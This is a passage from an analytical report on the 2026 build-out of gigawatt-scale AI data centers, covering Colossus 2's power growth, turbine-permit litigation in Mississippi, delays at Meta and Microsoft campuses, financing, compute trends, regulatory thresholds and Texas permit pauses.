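IT power then rose to 490 MW on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15, so in ten weeks the site added more than Prometheus had in total at the time. Epoch AI derived the June figure from the filing and checked it against the cooling equipment it could see, which would support about 850 MW, and the turbines, which would support about 900 MW. Both estimates are slightly lower, but close enough to confirm that most of the expansion had happened.

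Colossus 2 took 15.5 months to go from the first land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, compared with the 12 months xAI had projected. New Carlisle took 25 months and Abilene 29, but neither had an existing warehouse to start from, as Colossus 2 did.

In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. By the end of the month, the estimate was 1,246 MW. In August, Epoch AI had projected that the site would reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, when a third building is due, and that now looks realistic.

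SpaceXAI's own plan was much more ambitious. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company would have nearly 1.44 million GPUs in operation by the end of 2026 and was building a 1.2 GW power plant to run them. At about 2 kW of server power per chip, the additional 660,000 GPUs would need 1.5 GW of IT power. Epoch AI has recorded 300 MW of growth at Colossus 2 since then. Unless the company has a lot of uncounted capacity elsewhere, it would have to add the other 1.2 GW in December, which would take about six months even at last spring's pace.

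SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about 2027. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) expect one new building at Colossus 2 to take about five months and another, just across the state line, about four. They report that SpaceX has raised its company-wide plan for 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW, and that 3.6 GW is already under construction. They think 13 GW is possible. They have identified sites for more than 9 GW of it, but only a little over 8 GW of power that Musk controls.

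### Turbines, batteries and a promised grid connection

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but most of its electricity has come from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. According to Cleanview, an energy-data firm, xAI bought a disused Duke Energy power plant there, installed gas turbines, and sends the power to the data center over its own lines. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

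xAI rented turbines rather than ordering a conventional power plant. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis counted seven turbines of 35 MW each in Southaven. The supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had committed about two-thirds of its order book to xAI, and the two companies had formed a joint venture to own 900 MW of turbines. By July 2026 state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, as Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reported. That was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged.

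This was comfortably more than the 1.3 GW the site needed in June. By late November the site's facility power had reached an estimated 1.74 GW, almost as much as the whole July fleet could produce. Because turbines need maintenance, either SpaceXAI has found more power since July or the site can't run at full capacity all the time.

The site also has very large batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 Tesla Megapacks in a July satellite image, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage is being installed. That could run the site for more than three hours, far longer than SpaceXAI needs to smooth the rapid power swings of a training run. The extra storage would let the site keep running through turbine failures or stop drawing grid power during peak demand.

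On November 29 Musk announced that a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, would bring Colossus 2 almost another gigawatt. Peak demand for the whole city of Memphis is about two gigawatts, according to *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026). But *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that TVA has given no capacity, date or route, and that its last documented approval was only for a load above 100 MW. The site took five months to reach the figure Musk gave for it in January, so it makes sense to wait for TVA's confirmation before counting the additional power.

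### The dispute over turbine permits

The legal trouble began at Colossus 1. According to gentic.news, xAI had 35 turbines there, totaling 420 MW, and relied on a county rule that requires air permits only for generators that stay in place longer than 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, representing the NAACP's Memphis branch, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines and obtained permits for the remaining 15.

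xAI used a similar argument in Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that its Southaven turbines would need no permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, could emit roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Neighbors also complain of constant noise, and SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers.

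In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official testified that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national-security work. The Pentagon was also an xAI customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), written by lawyers for the NAACP, calls such citizen suits a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act.

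The court rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19 and xAI's own motion to dismiss on October 30. Judge Debra Brown ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but said this did not bind the court. She also confirmed that the NAACP has standing to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). The turbines can keep running while the case proceeds.

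Fines alone are unlikely to change much. The maximum is $124,426 per day for each violation, or about $1.2 billion a year if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day. Cleanview estimates in Gaffney's article that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 1,246 MW would earn $12 billion to $15 billion a year. An order to install pollution controls or switch off the turbines would hurt SpaceXAI much more than fines. Mississippi has since permitted 41 turbines, as Faisal reports, which should make the site less dependent on the exemption.

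### Finished buildings without electricity

Meta's buildings have been ready before their power plants, the opposite of SpaceXAI's experience. At Prometheus, Meta put up tents to save time, and each set of six depends on its own gas plant. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that on August 31, 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents, and turbines with 69 percent of the neighboring plant's capacity were running. The 12 northern tents looked finished, but none had a working power plant.

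The power plant for six of those northern tents was due in late 2026, and Epoch AI counts those six and the last two southern tents as operational from November 30. That raised its estimate for Prometheus from 471 to 676 MW, so 30 percent of the current figure is based on a schedule. In September, when a drone last flew over the site, the turbines at the northern plant were in place but not yet running. The last six tents may not be operational until the third quarter of 2028, about two years after Meta finished them.

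Hyperion has no operating capacity. By September 19, 2026, three of its nine buildings were complete, their cooling was nearly complete, and several other buildings were close to completion. But the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects to have the first two gas plants, which total 1,508 MW, only by the end of 2028, and a third in 2029. Epoch AI therefore expects the first 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and the full 2,064 MW a year later. In November 2025, it had expected the first phase in January 2028.

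That date may be too pessimistic, since Meta could start some buildings earlier with grid power or rented turbines. The cost of waiting is also limited, because most of a site's cost is computing equipment, which Meta doesn't have to buy until it can run it.

Stargate's campus in New Mexico will depend entirely on its own generation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a plan for up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. Cleanview found no public plans to connect the site to the grid, so it would have no other source of power if the gas or the fuel cells came late. Construction was also at an early stage in June 2026, when no building had a finished roof, and Epoch AI expects completion at the end of 2028.

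Microsoft's delay in Wisconsin probably came from a change of design rather than a shortage of power. The first Fairwater building there, with 369 MW of IT power, opened on April 16, 2026, only about a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. Microsoft then changed its plans for the rest of the site. Satellite images from May show workers preparing the ground for nine buildings of a new design where they had already leveled it for the old one. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now forecasts that the campus will be complete in May 2028, with 2,263 MW, instead of September 2027. The regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026, far more than one building can use.

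### New tenants and changed plans

The companies using these sites have changed, as have the construction dates. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. In June it began using part of Colossus 2, alongside SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. xAI built both sites to train its own models, but within two years of opening the first it was renting capacity to a direct competitor. Knuhtsen and colleagues also mention a deal with Google and expect SpaceX to become the world's largest AI cloud company.

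At Cleanview's rates, Colossus 1 alone could bring in $3.4 billion to $4.1 billion a year. Epoch AI puts the site's cost at $12.9 billion, so that revenue would cover it in three to four years, not counting electricity and other running costs.

OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene that would have taken the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power, and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW site instead. The new capacity at Abilene is still going ahead, but it no longer counts toward Stargate.

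By April 2026 Stargate had seven American sites, including a new one in Saline Township, Michigan. Epoch AI put their planned facility power at over 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.6 GW, at Abilene, was operating. Most of the rest is planned for four sites of 1.3 to 2.2 GW each, all due in late 2028. The site in Lordstown, Ohio, has turned out to be mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, with at most 0.3 GW of computing. The town has since banned future data centers.

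Both companies kept looking for more capacity. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's GPUs and that AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, in effect helping to pay for its own sales.

### Whether money will run out before power

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the five campuses in the table would cost about $168 billion. Until recently the largest companies could pay for such projects from their operating cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure (capex) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

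Once capex exceeds operating cash flow, companies have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. Further growth depends on whether investors believe demand will last. Each megawatt costs $38 million and brings in $10 million to $12 million a year, so investors need to believe demand will last at least three or four years for revenue to cover the cost. During that time, newer chips will make the existing ones less valuable.

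SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, enough for about 2 GW of IT power. Its plan for about 13 GW in 2027 would cost roughly $350 billion if the 13 GW is facility power, or $490 billion if it is IT power. The company would need several times what it raised in June, unless customers pay in advance or lenders accept customer contracts as security.

Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity. The construction records support this for now. At Prometheus and Hyperion, finished buildings are waiting for power plants, and none of the campuses covered here has power and buildings but no money for chips. The records can't settle the question, though, because satellite images show only projects that someone has already paid to start. If investors became more cautious,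 the first sign would be campuses that never break ground, which Epoch AI's database leaves out.

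## What the build-out implies for compute forecasts and governance

Delays at individual campuses have not yet slowed the overall pace. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Roughly 70 percent of the growth in computing capacity (on a logarithmic scale) therefore came from sites with more power, and 30 percent from chips that do more with each watt.

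These rates are based on only ten records for compute and six for power, and in two of the six New Carlisle exceeded its own earlier record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes at random to reflect its uncertainty, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year for compute and from 1.5 to 2.9 for power. The figure of 1.4 is therefore also uncertain, and it may be a little high. Colossus 1 opened with about 720 H100e per megawatt of IT power. In November 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1,180 and Abilene about 1,240, a gain of only 1.25 to 1.3 times a year.

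Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found slower growth from 2019 to 2025. The performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled about every year, while performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. The comparison is rough because they measured 16-bit performance and included the top ten systems rather than just the record-holder. But efficiency seems to have improved at about the same rate in both periods, so most of the acceleration since 2024 comes from faster growth in power.

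Such growth is hard to sustain. Pilz and colleagues projected from their trend that the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 GW, and they expected power to be the main constraint. If the faster growth since 2024 continued, the leading system would need about 23 GW of IT power by then, twice New York City's peak demand.

### The pause that has not started yet

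In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It thought the record for largest site would return to trend around the end of that year, when Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were due.

There has been no pause so far because Colossus 2 kept growing, from 1.11 million H100e in June to 1.475 million in late November, close to the trend line's value of about 1.45 million for that date. Epoch AI projected in August that the site's next building, due in February 2027, would take it to 1.82 million, again close to the trend.

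The expected recovery now looks weaker. In June, Epoch AI projected that Cedar Rapids would have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, when the trend would reach about 4.6 million. On October 30, it lowered its figure for the site's planned size to 2.25 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Hyperion has slipped to the end of 2028. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, should have 4.2 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, but the trend would be above 15 million by then.

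The power projections also suggest slower growth. The three records that Epoch AI expected for 2028 are at about half the trend level, and a line fitted to past and projected records slows to growth of 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI calls this "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown.

If every site opens three months late, as was typical in 2026, the power record is about 19 percent lower on any given date but grows just as fast. A delay of nearly a year, like Hyperion's, lowers the record by about half. Late power plants are therefore a bigger problem for the trend than late work inside the buildings.

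Forecasts based on visible construction can also be too low. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power in 15.5 months, so a company that breaks ground in early 2027 could still set a record in 2028. Forecasts based on announcements can be too high. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power, which leaves a quarter of the planned total in use. Epoch AI's projections would need a smaller discount because they only include sites already under construction. A slowdown in late 2027 and 2028 looks more likely than not.

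### What one campus could train

A campus's capacity sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, which researchers measure in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Abilene had 1,019,000 H100e in November 2026. Suppose that OpenAI used all of it for one model for 90 days, and that the chips achieved 30 percent of their peak speed, with the rest lost to waiting for data, failures and other inefficiencies:

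1,019,000 × 1.979×10^15 = 2.02×10^21 operations per second at peak

2.02×10^21 × 0.30 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 4.7×10^27 FLOP

The 30 percent is an assumed share of peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Chips run at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, so a run that relied on 16-bit numbers could total closer to 2.4×10^27 operations.

The largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, is much smaller. *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, puts it at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which Abilene could do in under ten days. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers have probably trained larger models since without disclosing the compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown 4.1 times a year over the long run. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 3.6×10^27 FLOP by December 2026, which would take Abilene 69 days. A single campus can therefore still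 keep up with the historical trend, but not for long if site capacity grows 3.3 times a year or less.

The largest runs are probably well below the ceiling, because companies rarely give a whole campus to one model. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2. Even a site with a single tenant serves users and runs many smaller experiments alongside its main training run. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the compute among these uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use, but its figures combine research, training and inference. If OpenAI used half of Abilene for one run, the 90-day total would be about 2.4×10^27 FLOP, still almost five times the estimate for Grok 4.

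The ceiling applies to one site, but a developer can link several. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million H100e, enough for 5.6×10^27 FLOP in 90 days if the link between them caused no losses. Epoch AI notes that training across campuses is still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below the frontier. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from the results, should make training across campuses easier because much of the work is generating attempts, which separate sites can do with little communication.

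### What compute thresholds still separate

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

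| Training compute | Example | Time using all of Abilene | Capacity needed to do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold | 4.6 hours | 2,200 H100e |
| 10^26 FLOP | California threshold | 1.9 days | 22,000 H100e |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (estimate) | 9.6 days | 108,000 H100e |
| 4.7×10^27 FLOP | Abilene's 90-day ceiling | 90 days | 1,019,000 H100e |

All figures assume 30 percent of peak 8-bit speed.

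Neither threshold meaningfully limits the owner of a gigawatt campus. They still separate developers who can rent thousands of chips for months from universities and small companies that can't. A cluster able to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 18 MW of IT power with chips like Abilene's, and would cost almost $700 million to build at Epoch AI's rate. These requirements keep the number of affected developers small, but that number will grow. Epoch AI has found that the number of notable models above any fixed threshold rises at an accelerating rate.

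The thresholds are less useful for ranking models by capability. The same list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^26 FLOP but its successor, GPT-5, at 6×10^25, below California's threshold. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but if the GPT-5 estimate is right, California's duties for each new frontier model would not cover GPT-5.

### What can be detected from outside

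Nobody can hide a gigawatt campus, and outsiders can tell roughly when it starts up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dated the opening of one building at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from satellite images that showed cars parked out front and colored streaks left by spinning fans. At another building, water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that the machines were still running.

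Computing capacity is much harder to estimate from images. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Users are also hard to identify. Epoch AI lists Meta as the user of the Cedar Rapids campus, but marks this as speculative.

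Electricity use could in principle reveal more. Large training runs cause the rapid power swings that xAI found in Memphis, while serving millions of separate users should produce a smoother load. But operators already even out these swings with batteries and software, so a utility's meter outside the campus may show a steady load in either case. An inspector would need measurements taken on the computers' side of the batteries, which would require the owner's cooperation.

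Satellite imagery is also a poor way to enforce the legal thresholds. Epoch AI generally looks for sites that will reach at least 100 MW of IT power. With chips like Abilene's, a 100 MW site could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about 80 days. A cluster of the same chips for a 10^25 FLOP run needs only about 2 MW and could fit inside an ordinary data center.

### Two proposals for verifying limits

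Verifying a limit on training therefore requires evidence from the chips themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part system. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, so that inspectors could rerun short segments and check that they produce the saved snapshots. Authorities would track chips from the factory onward to stop anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster. Inspectors would only have to check a small sample of chips, because a large run uses so many of them.

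The main technical objection is that the owner physically controls the chips and could tamper with them. Companies also worry that inspections would leak their methods, although Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential. Larger campuses also make timing harder, because if Abilene can pass 10^26 FLOP in two days, the chips must save snapshots often enough to catch a run that short.

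*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to move any cluster above 16 H100e into a monitored facility. Abilene could exceed the training limit in 28 minutes, whereas 16 H100s would need more than three years. The cluster limit would therefore make secret violations slow, unless someone combined many small clusters.

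But 16 H100s fit into two servers, so inspectors would depend on chip records, informants and intelligence services to find hidden chips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the proposal restricts some AI research too. Those restrictions are harder to verify than limits on chip use and would be much more controversial. The proposal would also need the United States and China to agree to limits well below what their companies already do.

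Gigawatt campuses are the easiest part of either scheme because there are few of them, their locations are public, and a small group of companies owns them.

### Who owns the capacity

SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft each own one of the five largest known sites. Together the sites have about 4.4 GW of IT power, or 28 percent of the total at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The United States had about 75 percent of total performance in early 2025 and China had 15 percent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the shares are approximate, but missing data could not easily explain such a large American lead.

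AI developers do not always own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, relies on chips that Amazon and SpaceXAI own. A rule for chip owners would therefore cover the infrastructure behind several leading developers while applying to only a handful of companies, most of them under American law. This concentration also gives those owners a lot of influence over which developers can grow.

China's sites are much smaller. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, using the June figure for Colossus 2. With the late-November figure, Horinger's 81,000 H100e come to about 5.5 percent. In Epoch AI's June data, Alibaba's Zhangbei campus was larger than Horinger, at about 130,000 H100e, or 9 percent of Colossus 2.

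Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in electricity than in computing capacity. It has 170 MW of IT power, 14 percent of Colossus 2's, but gets only about 40 percent as much computing capacity from each megawatt. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

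More power alone will not close the gap. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of IT power would provide about 480,000 H100e, less than half of what Abilene has now. Newer Huawei chips could raise that figure.

### State and local permits

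In the United States, state and local governments control new sites more directly than any AI law does. They are mostly concerned with electricity, water and air, as are opponents of data centers. Supporters usually point to investment, tax revenue and construction jobs. In the Memphis turbine dispute, the federal government also cited national security.

Texas, which has more of the sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state, tried two pauses in 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections for data centers until regulators had audited every pending project. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of 474 GW of requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is about 427 GW, as much as current demand on the American grid, according to *Power & grid demand*.

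Several utilities and power producers supported the audit because most of these projects will never be built. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reports that they wanted the state to weed out speculative requests. Gas and equipment companies expected the uncertainty to push more developers toward on-site power. According to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, the audit covered power and water sources, tax incentives, effects on communities, and ownership. It did not affect sites already in operation.

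In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to pause permits for data center projects, which closed off the option of building power plants on site. Air permits matter more in Texas than elsewhere because the state has no general law on where such plants may go and no environmental policy act. The University of Houston Law Center therefore considers the air permit the main state approval that can affect private power campuses.

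Critics think even this check is weak. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that regulators have let data centers start up thousands of pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. One rancher next to the Abilene campus learned of OpenAI's plans only after construction had begun.

Accounts differ on how complete the September pause was. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, describes 35 permitting actions that two advocacy groups found in the following weeks, but Cleanview saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months. Both findings can be right, since the advocacy groups may have counted other kinds of permits.

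Abbott then lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause until the state adopts stricter rules. Within two weeks of the election, Abbott's administration was approving permits again, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. One permit allows SpaceX to install 35 mobile gas generators.

On November 19 the power company VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 gas engines, with a capacity of 2,582 MW, at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus. Thomas reported the next day that VoltaGrid's previous permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Construction continued during the two-month pause, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the campus to be complete until late 2028, so the pause may not delay completion.

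A longer pause could have a larger effect, but only on when and where companies build. It would not restrict what they train at existing sites, and they could move new projects to other states. The Texas audit does not cover the safety of AI models. Hinojosa takes over from Abbott in January 2027. By November 20, data centers in Texas already had permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, more than the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.
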